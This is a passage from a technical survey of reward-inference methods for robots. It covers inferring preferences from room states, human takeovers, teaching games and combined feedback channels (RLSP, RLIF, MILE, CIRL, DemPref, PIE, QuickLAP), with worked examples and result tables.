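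Here $T$ is the number of steps Alice has been acting, and $\pi_w$ gives the probability of each action for a noisily rational person with reward weights $w$. The last factor is the probability that the action changes the room as this past requires. The robot looks for the weights that make the present state most likely, using a prior that discourages extreme values. Each update averages the maximum-entropy updates for all possible pasts, weighted by how likely each past is.

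Suppose a person who doesn't care about a vase breaks it on 10% of trips past it, and a person who cares breaks it on 1%. After 20 trips, the vase has a 12% chance of being intact if the person doesn't care and an 82% chance if they do. A robot that started with even odds and finds the vase intact should be 87% sure that the person cares. After five trips, it should be only 62% sure. If the vase stands on a high shelf where nobody could bump into it, its survival is no evidence of whether the person cares.

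Shah and colleagues tested RLSP on small grids with a simulated Alice. The written reward usually left out something she wanted, and the robot added the inferred reward to it. They compared RLSP with following the written reward alone and with two penalties for side effects. One penalizes any change in the room's features, and the other, relative reachability, penalizes actions that make other states harder to reach.

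| Test | Written reward only | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples without being told | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep a train powered, as instructed | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
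| Keep a train powered without being told | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot with the penalty for change immediately broke the toy train, because a broken train stays in one place. RLSP could also infer tasks. It inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked. In the battery test, one of two batteries was missing and the train was running, so the robot used the remaining battery to keep the train going. RLSP also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, which explains the missing battery nearly as well.

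RLSP broke the distant vase because Alice had never had a reason to walk near it. When the robot treated every starting position for Alice as equally likely, it avoided this vase too, because some of those positions would have taken her past it.

The robot also needs a reasonable estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If its estimate is too short, it remains unsure what she wants. If its estimate is too long, it still learns what to avoid but may miss tasks, because it would infer that someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps didn't care much about apples.

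These tests assumed that the robot knew the effect of every action, that a designer had listed the relevant features, and that a program could go through every possible state. Shah and colleagues point out that the inferred reward usually favours leaving things as they are, which conflicts with most instructions. They also question whether a robot should do tasks it has inferred, because it might do them instead of what Alice asked for.

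### Running the simulation backwards

No program can list every past of a robot with continuously moving joints. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, therefore trained neural networks to guess the previous action and the previous state. Their method, Deep RLSP, repeats three steps:

1. It starts from the observed state and simulates a short stretch of the past.
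2. From the earliest point it reaches, it simulates forwards, using the behaviour that its current reward weights favour.
3. It changes the weights to favour features of the backward simulation over those of the forward one.

If the current weights reward breaking a vase that is intact, the forward simulation breaks it and the backward one doesn't, so the update lowers the reward for broken vases. A neural network also learns the features, so a designer doesn't have to list them, but the method still needs a simulator.

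Lindner and colleagues tested it on simulated bodies, using states from a policy already trained on the true reward. They compared it with a much simpler method that rewards only similarity to the observed states. The table shows average scores from ten observed states.

| Task | Policy that produced the states | Deep RLSP | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 |
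| Run backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 |
| Balance a pole | 1,000 | 335 | 3 |

A snapshot of a running body includes the speed of its joints, so it shows most of what the task requires. Simulating the past helped more with skills that are harder to infer from a snapshot. From a single state, Deep RLSP learned to balance the running body on its front leg and hop slowly forwards, though it sometimes fell over. Rewarding only similarity to that state didn't reproduce this skill. A trained policy also provides much clearer evidence than a household does, because everything the policy does serves one known reward.

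### Treating a takeover as a penalty

When a person takes control from a robot, their movements show one way to fix the problem, and the timing of the takeover is also evidence. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) turns that timing into a reward by giving −1 to the robot's last action before a takeover and 0 to every other action. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on all the data, including the person's actions.

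The RLIF paper gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment. With RLIF, the car learns to avoid situations that lead to a takeover, because the penalty for a takeover also lowers the value of earlier actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action ten steps earlier still receives about 35% of the penalty. The driver needs to recognise danger but doesn't need to respond perfectly.

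The researchers simulated a supervisor with poor control skills but a separate, often much better, ability to detect when the robot was going wrong. They compared RLIF with HG-DAgger, which copies the supervisor's actions. The table shows results for the least skilled supervisors, scaled so that a reference expert scores 100.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, well-timed takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
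|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walk on two legs | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hop on one leg | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Well-timed takeovers clearly helped, although the hopping robot also did fairly well with random ones, and its results varied widely between runs. When Luo and colleagues made the supervisor's judgement less accurate, the trained policies got worse.

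In tests with a human operator, RLIF also trained a real robot arm to insert a peg with 1.5 millimetres of clearance. This took six rounds, or about 20 minutes, and the arm succeeded every time. The arm learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds, with 95% success.

At the coffee desk, an owner who takes over whenever the mug nears the laptop would teach the arm to stay away from the laptop. But RLIF gives a mistake nobody notices the same reward as good behaviour, and a near miss with the laptop the same penalty as a slightly crooked cup.

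### Modelling when a person steps in

Korkmaz and Bıyık try to explain the decision to intervene. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, and less likely if they expect the robot to stop. Their model gives the probability of a takeover for a person who has action $a$ in mind:

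$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s, a) = \Phi\big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat{\pi}}[Q(s,a')] - c\big)$$

$Q$ is the value of an action in state $s$, $\hat{\pi}$ is what the person expects the robot to do, and $c$ represents the effort of taking over. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. The person has to rely on expectations because they decide before the robot moves.

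Suppose the person's own action would keep the jar safe and $c$ is 2. The losses below are invented.

| Situation | Expected loss without a takeover | Probability of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Glass jar | 4 | 98% |
| Plastic jar | 1 | 16% |
| Glass jar, but the person expects the robot to stop | 0.5 | 7% |

The model also uses moments when nobody steps in as evidence that the robot's expected action was good enough. Here, "good enough" means that any improvement the person could have made would not have been worth much more than the effort of taking over.

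MILE trains one neural network as the robot's policy and another to model the person's expectations of the robot. Both learn to predict when the person took over, and the policy also learns from the actions the person then took. MILE doesn't produce a separate reward function. If the person is noisily rational, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference in their log probabilities, so the policy can stand in for the action-value function $Q$.

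MILE did best or tied for best in four simulated tasks, but the simulated people decided when to intervene using the same model that MILE assumes. A test with a real robot arm and a human operator is better evidence. The arm had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole and started with a policy that couldn't do it. After four rounds of three attempts each, it succeeded 80% of the time, while methods based on copying improved little.

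In a study with ten people, who intervened about 30–40% of the time, the model predicted takeovers better than both an ordinary neural network and a rule that always predicted no takeover. However, the researchers set $c$ by hand for each task, so the results don't show that the model can measure how much effort a takeover requires from a particular person.

### What silence can mean

Bıyık treats the absence of a takeover as positive feedback only when the person is present and able to intervene. The person's attention matters just as much. Suppose 20% of a robot's actions are bad, and an attentive person steps in for 90% of the bad actions and 5% of the good ones. About 2.6% of the actions that person lets pass are bad, compared with 20% for someone who isn't watching and never steps in.

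| Share of the time the person is watching | Chance that an action was bad if nobody stepped in |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 10% | 19% |

When a person watches the robot only a tenth of the time, their silence is almost no evidence of whether they approve. A robot that assumed Candon's busy Space Invaders players were watching it would have taken their lack of feedback for approval.

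An attentive person may also stay silent because they trust the robot to recover. If the arm has always turned away from the laptop in time, a person watching has no reason to grab it halfway. Their silence is evidence of what they expected and shouldn't count as approval if the arm fails to turn. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see whether a failure is recoverable, which their model can't represent because it uses only the current state. The model also assumes that people know what the robot is likely to do.

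Other things being equal, MILE's formula predicts that people take over more often when they expect a robot to do badly. In the shape-fitting study described earlier, when corrections were necessary, people took over less often if they expected the robot to do badly. If tiredness was the reason, the cost of intervening rises over time, and the formula should not treat $c$ as constant.

### Acting differently for a robot that is learning

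Most reward inference assumes that a person does the task well, as if no robot were there. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher might take longer and show where the spare coffee is, or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats learning from a person's actions as a game between the person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. If the person wants coffee, for example, the robot is rewarded when the person gets coffee, not when the robot does. At each step, both see the situation and each other's past actions, then choose what to do next. Because they share a reward, both gain when the person teaches the robot what to do.

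Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. The person first makes two items, each either a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, and the robot initially assigns equal probability to every way of splitting the value between them.

| Person makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
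|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.80 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Someone working alone should make two paperclips. If a robot will learn from what the person does, the person should make one of each, because giving up 0.04 now gains 3.20 later. This holds even if the robot assumes the person is just doing the task. With these numbers, making one of each is the best choice whenever a paperclip's value is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

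The robot can infer the wrong value if it misjudges whether someone is teaching. If it assumes the person is teaching and sees them make two paperclips, it concludes that they value a paperclip at more than 0.55. But a person who hadn't noticed the robot would also make two if they valued a paperclip at 0.52, which the robot has now ruled out.

In a navigation example, a simulated expert heads for the place with the highest reward, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. A demonstration designed to teach also includes a visit to another good place, which gives the robot a better estimate of the whole reward function. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to compute the best joint behaviour for the human and robot. This let them solve larger problems, in which the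 ideal human taught and the robot did better by interpreting the human's actions as teaching. Real people may teach less well, or not think of teaching at all.

The state of a room has an advantage here if people arranged it before the robot arrived, because they weren't arranging it for the robot. Once they know the robot learns from the room, they may start leaving things out as hints.

### When actions don't reflect preferences

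All these methods assume that people's actions reveal what they want, but this assumption can fail when people act out of habit. Suppose someone puts their mug to the left of the laptop every morning because they did so on the first day and never thought about it again. If the robot counts 30 mornings as 30 separate choices, the evidence favours a mild preference for the left (a 73% chance of choosing it) over indifference by more than 80,000 to 1, compared with about 1.5 to 1 if it counts them as one choice.

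People may also lack better options. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, who is too busy to clean his messy room. A robot without information about his workload might infer that he likes the mess. AIhub's interview with Candon mentions that some cooks clean up as they go and others leave the dishes until the end. A robot that finds a full sink can't tell whether the cook prefers to wait or hasn't had time to wash up. The choice model can handle such cases only if the robot has information about the person's other options and the time or effort they would have taken. Conversely, people want some things that took no effort to obtain. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air, which RLSP wouldn't identify as something people value.

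Other people's choices can mislead the robot too. If a tall flatmate keeps the mugs on the top shelf, a robot may conclude that everyone in the flat likes them there, including someone who needs a chair to reach them. Lindner and colleagues note that their method assumes that one person arranged the environment, although people who share a space constrain each other. Better estimates of effort wouldn't solve this, because the position of a mug doesn't show who put it there. Shah and colleagues suggest that when the inferred reward conflicts with an instruction, the robot could ask the person about the conflict.

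## Combining several kinds of feedback in one estimate

An owner watching a robot arm carry coffee past a laptop might frown, press "bad", push the arm away, and later pick the better of two clips. All four are evidence of what the owner wants, but the robot has to express them in a common form before it can combine them.

### Reward-rational choice

Jeon and colleagues do this by treating every signal as a choice that roughly maximises the person's reward, which they call a reward-rational choice. For each channel, the designer specifies the set of options the person chose from. The designer also supplies a grounding function, $\psi$, which maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. A robot can't compute the reward of a button press, but it can compute the reward of a path. The noisily rational choice model then becomes

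$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average reward over the paths an option could stand for, such as the single path shown in a clip or every path that obeys an instruction.

| Signal | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
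|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Clip A or clip B | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |
| Correction | Every way of displacing the arm | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Button press | "Good" or "bad" | "Good": what the robot did. "Bad": what the person expected it to do |
| Off switch | Switch off or do nothing | Off: the path so far, then standing still. Nothing: the rest of the planned path |

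The entry for the button press uses MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that people judge a robot against their expectations. Suppose the arm takes the direct path past the laptop when its owner expected the detour. With $\beta$ at 1, the worried owner from the earlier examples has a 73% chance of pressing "bad", and the coffee drinker has a 5% chance. These figures match those for a comparison of the two paths because the robot now treats the press as one.

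This treatment requires the robot to guess what the person expected. Also, if the arm does exactly what the person expected, both buttons stand for the same path, so the model oddly predicts a "bad" press half the time.

Pressing the off switch is informative because the owner could have let the arm continue. They chose to stop it, so they probably value the rest of the planned path less than an arm standing still with an undelivered mug. The robot learns that the path was bad, but not which path would have been better. As with every feedback channel, this inference depends on the designer having listed the right options.

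### Multiplying the evidence

Once every signal has a likelihood, the robot can multiply them. For signals $c_1$ to $c_n$,

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r, \mathcal{C}_i, \beta_i)$$

Each signal has its own options and its own $\beta$. The formula assumes that the signals are conditionally independent, which means that one signal wouldn't help the robot predict another if it already knew the person's wishes.

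Suppose a robot considers only two hypotheses, that its owner cares about the laptop and that the owner doesn't, and gives them even odds at the start. Its arm passes close to the laptop, and the owner presses "bad" and frowns. The likelihoods in the table are invented.

| Evidence so far | Likelihood of the new signal if the owner cares | If the owner doesn't care | Probability that the owner cares |
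|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50% |
| "Bad" press | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Press and one frown | 0.5 | 0.3 | 88% |
| Press and five frowns, counted separately | 0.5⁵ = 0.031 | 0.3⁵ = 0.0024 | 98% |

The press multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The frown multiplies them by only 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7, because people frown for many reasons.

In the last row, a camera checks the owner's face five times during the same frown, and the robot treats each reading as new evidence. The probability that the owner doesn't care falls from 12% to under 2%, although the owner reacted only once. A designer can prevent this by counting one reaction per event, or by raising each reading's likelihood to the power of one fifth, which brings the probability back to 12%.

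Signals from different channels can overlap too. If this owner always frowns while pressing "bad", the frown adds no information beyond the press, and the probability should stay at 82%. Counting the frown as further evidence is a harder mistake to notice than counting five readings of one face separately, because a press and a frown look like separate sources.

When signals add new information, several weak ones together can resolve ambiguity that no single one could. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated arm that trades efficiency against its distances from a person and a table. They start with 1,371 candidate sets of weights and treat each signal as a strict constraint, which is the limit of the choice model when the person never errs.

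First, a designer chooses reward weights that work in two training scenes. Many other weights give the same paths there, but some of them bring the arm too close to the person or the table in two new scenes. The robot then shows an inefficient path and a person improves it, which rules out weights that give up too much efficiency to keep the arm away from the table. One comparison rules out the remaining bad weights, and all those left produce the right path in all four scenes. The researchers derived all the feedback from known weights, so the example shows how the signals complement each other when nobody makes a mistake.

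### What the choice of channel reveals

When a person can either push the arm or switch it off, their choice between the two is also feedback. Switching off an arm that they could easily have pushed to a better path suggests that no available push would have been good enough. Jeon and colleagues call this choice of feedback type a meta-choice. It breaks the independence assumption because the signals a person sends depend on which channels are available.

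One model splits the person's decision into two stages. The person first chooses a type of feedback, and is more likely to choose types that tend to lead to good robot behaviour. They then choose a signal of that type. The first stage has its own rationality coefficient, $\beta_0$, which measures how carefully people choose the type.

In a test on a grid with lava, a simulated person could correct the robot or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was the best choice. A robot that considered the unused corrections became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the off signal. In another layout, a correction was the best choice, and the robot inferred from the unused off switch that reaching the goal mattered.

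This extra inference is risky when people choose channels for other reasons. An owner might hit the off switch because it is nearer than the robot's arm. In the simulations, the robot's estimates became much worse when it assumed a careful choice but the person had picked at random. Jeon and colleagues suggest ignoring the meta-choice for people who seem bad at choosing between channels, and note that a designer could also add the person's effort to the model.

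### Why each channel needs its own beta

A person may answer comparisons almost perfectly but be clumsy with a joystick. If the robot uses the same $\beta$ for both, it gives too much weight to the joystick input or too little to the comparisons.

Suppose the worried owner picks the detour in a comparison, then tries to demonstrate it but loses control and steers the arm along the direct path. To keep the arithmetic short, assume these are the only two paths. The robot starts by giving equal probability to the worried owner's weights and the coffee drinker's, and uses a $\beta$ of 1 for the comparison.

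| $\beta$ assumed for the demonstration | Probability of the worried owner's weights |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% |
| 1 | 81% |
| 5 | 9% |

If $\beta$ is low, the demonstration barely changes the robot's estimate from the 94% that the comparison alone would have given, but if $\beta$ is high, one slip of the joystick outweighs a correct answer.

The coefficient also affects which question the robot should ask. Ghosal and colleagues had a simulated robot choose between demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops according to how much information it expected from each. As they had expected, demonstrations were the most informative when people were careful, since each demonstration is a choice among all possible paths. But comparisons were more informative when people were careless, even with the same $\beta$ for both types of feedback. A careless demonstrator often picks one of the many paths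 that reveal little, while in a comparison the robot can select two informative paths to offer.

The researchers then separated the two uses of $\beta$, choosing questions and interpreting answers. When simulated people were poor at demonstrations ($\beta$ of 0.1) and excellent at comparisons ($\beta$ of 10), most of the harm from using a default of 1 came from the robot asking the wrong questions. When the default was too high for every feedback channel and demonstrations were the most reliable, the harm came mainly from how the robot interpreted the answers.

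The researchers also had seven people each give five demonstrations and five comparisons on a grid for each of five known reward functions. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. For each reward function, the researchers fitted $\beta$ to the person's feedback on the other four. The fitted values improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons.

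A designer still has to find these values. Asking someone to pretend they have a particular reward function is feasible in a simple grid world but awkward in a home. Ghosal and colleagues also did not account for the time and mental effort that each type of feedback takes, so their robot might request a tiring demonstration that adds only slightly more information.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

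DemPref, which Palan, Landolfi and colleagues published in 2019, fixes the order of the channels in advance. As Stanford AI Lab explains in a post by the researchers, demonstrations are rich in information but often inaccurate, while comparisons are accurate but slow to narrow down the possibilities. DemPref therefore starts with demonstrations $\xi_1$ to $\xi_n$ and uses them to form a prior over reward functions $R$:

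$$P(R \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\xi_i)\Big)$$

The robot then asks for comparisons, selected by volume removal, and updates this prior with the answers. In simulation, it needed far fewer comparisons when it started from demonstrations.

The formula omits $\beta$, so it gives a smooth demonstration and a shaky one the same weight. It also omits the sum over other paths the person could have shown. Later comparisons can correct a poor prior, but this takes longer if the demonstration was misleading.

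The researchers also added the demonstration to each question as a third option, because their program often generated two clips so bad that people had trouble choosing between them. People then ranked all three. If a person ranked a new clip first, that clip replaced the demonstration in the next question. Every question therefore included at least one reasonable attempt, and the ranking gave more information than a single winner would have.

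Fifteen people trained a real robot arm to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle, using both DemPref and a method that learned only from demonstrations. They gave the demonstrations with a joystick. One experienced user's demonstration was jerky and stopped short of the target. In a slightly different test scene, a robot trained only on demonstrations avoided the obstacle so strongly that it never tried to reach the target. Participants overwhelmingly rated the DemPref robot as better at the task and preferred to train it.

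Participants didn't find DemPref easier to use, however. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question and couldn't prepare questions in advance because each depended on the previous answers. One participant pointed out that giving demonstrations alone took less time overall. The study doesn't show what people could have achieved by spending the extra time on more or better demonstrations.

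In simulation, Jeon and colleagues found some support for DemPref's order. When their robot could choose either type of feedback, demonstrations were most useful at first and comparisons later. But their simulated people made no mistakes. Results from Ghosal and colleagues suggest that the robot might do better to start with comparisons if the demonstrator is careless.

### Combining feedback without preset features

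Multiplying likelihoods is simplest when a designer has already listed the features. Someone teaching a factory arm to attach chair legs may care about the angle of the leg, which the designer didn't list. Mehta and Losey address this in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* by training a neural network to give the person's input a higher score than nearby alternatives.

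For a demonstration, the alternatives are the slightly deformed copies described earlier. A correction covers only part of the motion, and the robot stores it together with the path it was following before the person stepped in. For a preference, the person ranks several of the robot's attempts. All three types train the same reward model, so the person can give them in any order, for example by starting with a demonstration, fixing the angle of the chair leg with a push, and later ranking a few attempts.

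The method trains several networks, which the robot can use to choose attempts for the person to rank, aiming to reduce its uncertainty about the reward as much as possible. It then uses constrained optimisation to search directly for a high-scoring path that the arm can follow. Trial-and-error learning would be slow and possibly unsafe with a person's hands on the arm.

In simulations and tests with real robot arms, the method learned tasks more accurately than earlier methods that combined two types of feedback, especially when the task was new or unexpected. Participants in a user study also preferred it to imitation-learning methods that combine several types of feedback. The network can use known features as additional inputs. A robot given the leg's angle as a feature only needs to learn how much weight to give it, while a robot without that feature also has to learn from the person's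 feedback that the angle matters.

### A person's own work as a second channel

Like the systems above, INQUIRE (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) relies on a dedicated teacher, who answers the robot's questions. Whatever the type of feedback, INQUIRE turns each answer into a set of accepted behaviours and a set of rejected ones. For a demonstration, the accepted set contains the demonstrated behaviour and the rejected set contains the alternatives.

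*Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to people who are busy with their own part of a task. It calls its method PIE, for "Preference learning from Implicit and Explicit feedback". In the paper's task, a robot fetches pizza ingredients and a person puts them on the pizza. Both know the recipe, but only the person knows how they want the team to work, for example with cheese before sauce, or with only one ingredient on the shared workspace at a time.

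PIE assumes that these preferences apply to both partners. It gives them separate rewards with the same weights, $w$:

$$R_{\text{robot}} = G_{\text{robot}} + \kappa\, w \cdot \phi_{\text{robot}}, \qquad R_{\text{person}} = G_{\text{person}} + \kappa\, w \cdot \phi_{\text{person}}$$

Here $G$ rewards progress on the recipe, $\phi$ contains the features of an action, and $\kappa$ sets how much preferences count relative to progress. The pizza task has eight weights, six for the order of ingredients and two for the workspace. Because the weights are shared, a person who adds cheese before sauce also gives evidence about which ingredient the robot should fetch first.

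At each step, the program does the following:

1. The robot acts and observes what the person does.
2. The program records the person's action as accepted and everything else they could have done as rejected.
3. If the person presses "good", it records the robot's action as accepted and the robot's other options as rejected. A "bad" press reverses the two sets. If the person presses nothing, it records nothing about the robot's action.
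4. It adjusts a collection of candidate weights to make all the feedback so far more likely, starting from the previous estimates.

The likelihood of one piece of feedback is the share of the total that belongs to the accepted set, $f^+$:

$$P(f^+ \mid w) = \frac{\sum_{a \in f^+} \exp\big(\beta_m R(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a \in f^+ \cup f^-} \exp\big(\beta_m R(s,a)\big)}$$

Here $f^-$ is the rejected set, and $\beta_m$ depends on whether the feedback is a press or one of the person's own actions. $R$ is the robot's reward when the feedback is a press and the person's reward when it is an action.

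This formula makes praise more specific than criticism. If the robot has four equally good options, the model predicts a "good" press only a quarter of the time, because "good" means the chosen action beats the other three, while "bad" means only that at least one of the other three would have been better.

If the robot has brought only sauce, the fact that the person adds it is weak evidence that they wanted it first. PIE assumes that people consider only the immediate reward of each action. Candon and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for large steps such as adding an ingredient, but not for tasks where the reward comes much later.

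### PIE in simulation

Candon and colleagues simulated 100 collaborations of ten pizzas each. They measured the distance between the true weights and the robot's estimate, averaged over three levels of rationality ($\beta$ of 0.1, 1 and 10). The final distance was 0.15 with both kinds of feedback, 0.25 with presses alone and 0.24 with actions alone.

$\beta$ had a large effect that the averages don't show. The simulated person's presses were always correct, but in the first condition the robot assumed a $\beta$ of 0.1, which treats presses as almost random. Its error from presses alone in that condition was 0.44, the worst result in the experiment. With a $\beta$ of 1 or 10, the error from combined feedback was 0.08 or 0.09, significantly lower than in any other condition.

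In a second simulation, the robot sometimes assumed the wrong $\beta$ for the person's actions. This generally increased the error, most clearly when the person's $\beta$ was 1 and the robot assumed 10. Ghosal and colleagues likewise found that overestimating people's rationality does the most harm. The assumption about presses mattered less, with an error of 0.10 for a $\beta$ of 10 and 0.12 for a $\beta$ of 1.

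These conditions were favourable for combining feedback because the simulated person pressed a button after every robot action and chose their own actions using the same formula that PIE uses to interpret those actions.

### PIE with people

The 21 participants, 16 of them students, worked with a robot arm at a table with two illuminated buttons. A small tabletop robot called Shutter explained the task and occasionally reminded them to give feedback. Each person made a practice pizza, chose a preference from a set, and talked through hypothetical situations to make sure they understood that preference. They then made three pizzas with the robot arm.

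The researchers ran the learning afterwards on the recorded data, so people never saw the robot adapt. They used each person's practice pizza to fit one $\beta$ for presses and another for actions. This is a practical form of the calibration that Ghosal and colleagues recommend, although a single pizza provides little data for fitting two coefficients.

The conflict rate in the table is the share of actions that would differ from the best ones if the robot followed its learned weights.

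| | Presses only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the weights | 1.005 | 0.911 | 0.849 |
| Conflict rate | 47% | 33% | 36% |

Combined feedback gave the lowest error, but the overall difference between the three conditions was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07). Presses alone did significantly worse than the average of the three. Candon and colleagues did not test pairs of conditions against each other, and they advise caution about the result.

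Using the person's actions alone produced the fewest conflicts, but the difference from combined feedback was only three percentage points. This is well within the uncertainty of the estimates, so it doesn't show that the button presses did harm. The value of the buttons is still in doubt, because people had to interrupt their cooking to press them and needed reminders to do so, yet the presses didn't clearly improve on what the robot could learn by watching. The case for adding actions to presses is stronger, since both measures improved by a larger amount.

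All the errors were far larger than in simulation. Three pizzas provide less evidence than ten, and real people probably depart from the choice model in ways that simulated people couldn't.

Maroto-Gómez, Malfaz and colleagues (2024, *International Journal of Social Robotics*) report a clearer advantage for combined feedback. In a long-term experiment with 24 people in three groups, their social robot learned which activities to offer each user. The robot asked the first group how much they liked each activity, estimated this for the second group from measures of how they interacted, and used both methods with the third. They judged learning by the correlation between initial and final activity scores, and the third group did best.

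The type of feedback had no effect on how engaged people were or how many activities they did. Groups averaged eight people, so individual differences could also have influenced the comparison. Candon and colleagues avoided that problem by applying all three methods to the same people's data. The two studies also use different kinds of implicit feedback. Someone who spends a long time on an activity may like it or be struggling with it, whereas adding cheese before sauce relates directly to the preference PIE is designed to learn.

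### Six simulated kinds of feedback

Adding more kinds of feedback doesn't always help. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained separate reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. A description gives a score to a group of similar situations and actions rather than to a single attempt. They tested the models in ten environments, including simulated walking, an arm that pushes an object, and driving.

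The two kinds of descriptive feedback generally produced the best policies, although demonstrations did best for a simulated swimmer. Other types of feedback often matched or beat ordinary comparisons. When the researchers added noise, reward models trained on descriptions lost little accuracy, while those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more.

The descriptions had an advantage they wouldn't have if people provided them, because a program sorted the data into as many as 10,000 groups and gave each group its average true reward. Nobody could score that many groups of joint positions, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice.

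They then combined all six reward models by averaging their predictions. A second version gave more weight to models that were more certain. Unlike multiplying likelihoods, this approach learns a separate reward function from each type of feedback and then merges the results. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the combination matched the best single type of feedback. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse.

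A designer who knew in advance which type worked best could therefore have used it alone and done at least as well in both cases. Accuracy on recorded data was a poor predictor of which type would work best. A simulated humanoid learned to move almost as well as an expert from reward models that correlated only weakly with the true reward, while a four-legged robot performed poorly even though its reward models correlated strongly with the true reward. In preliminary experiments, some combinations of fewer types did better than all six together.

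## Reading instructions and behaviour together

Someone who tells a robot arm to "stay away" hasn't said what it should avoid. Pulling the arm around a laptop shows where it should go, but the reason could be the laptop, the person sitting next to it or the edge of the desk. The methods in the previous section give each signal its own likelihood and multiply the likelihoods. Several newer methods also use a language model to interpret one signal in light of the other.

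### QuickLAP: explaining a correction while making it

QuickLAP, a method by Abi Nader and colleagues, is for people who correct a robot and talk at the same time. In their main example, a partly self-driving car approaches traffic cones. The driver steers away and says "Stay far from the cones!" The steering also moves the car off the centre of its lane, so the push-only update would change the weights on both features.

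QuickLAP calls a language model twice, each time giving it the remark, a description of the scene, the robot's current weights and how much the correction changed each feature.

1. The first call marks each feature as relevant to the remark or not. These marks form a mask.
2. The second call proposes a change $\mu$ to each weight and gives a confidence between 0 and 1.

The mask determines the precision $\Lambda$, or how strongly the robot resists changing each feature's current weight, which is low for relevant features and high for the rest. The model's confidence determines a variance $\sigma^2$, which is near zero when confidence is high and large when it is low.

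For a single feature, let $\Delta\Phi$ be the change that the correction caused in the feature and $\delta$ the change the robot should make to the weight. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is

$$\delta\,\Delta\Phi \;-\; \frac{\Lambda}{2}\,\delta^2 \;-\; \frac{(\mu - \delta)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The first term is the evidence from the correction, the second keeps the weight near its current value, and the third pulls it towards the language model's proposal. The best $\delta$ is where the slope is zero:

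$$\Delta\Phi - \Lambda\delta + \frac{\mu - \delta}{\sigma^2} = 0$$

Multiplying by $\sigma^2$ and solving for $\delta$ gives the update:

$$\delta = \frac{\sigma^2\,\Delta\Phi + \mu}{\Lambda\sigma^2 + 1}$$

The table applies it to the cones, with invented numbers.

| | Distance from cones | Distance from lane centre |
|---|---|---|
| Change caused by the steering, $\Delta\Phi$ | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Relevant to the remark | Yes | No |
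| Proposed weight change, $\mu$ | 1.0 | 0 |
| Variance, $\sigma^2$ | 0.25 | 10 |
| Precision, $\Lambda$ | 1 | 100 |
| Weight change from steering and remark | 0.88 | 0.003 |
| Weight change from steering alone ($\Lambda = 1$) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

If the car learned from the steering alone, it would learn to reward driving off-centre almost as much as avoiding cones. Adding the remark more than doubles the change to the cone weight and leaves the lane weight almost unchanged.

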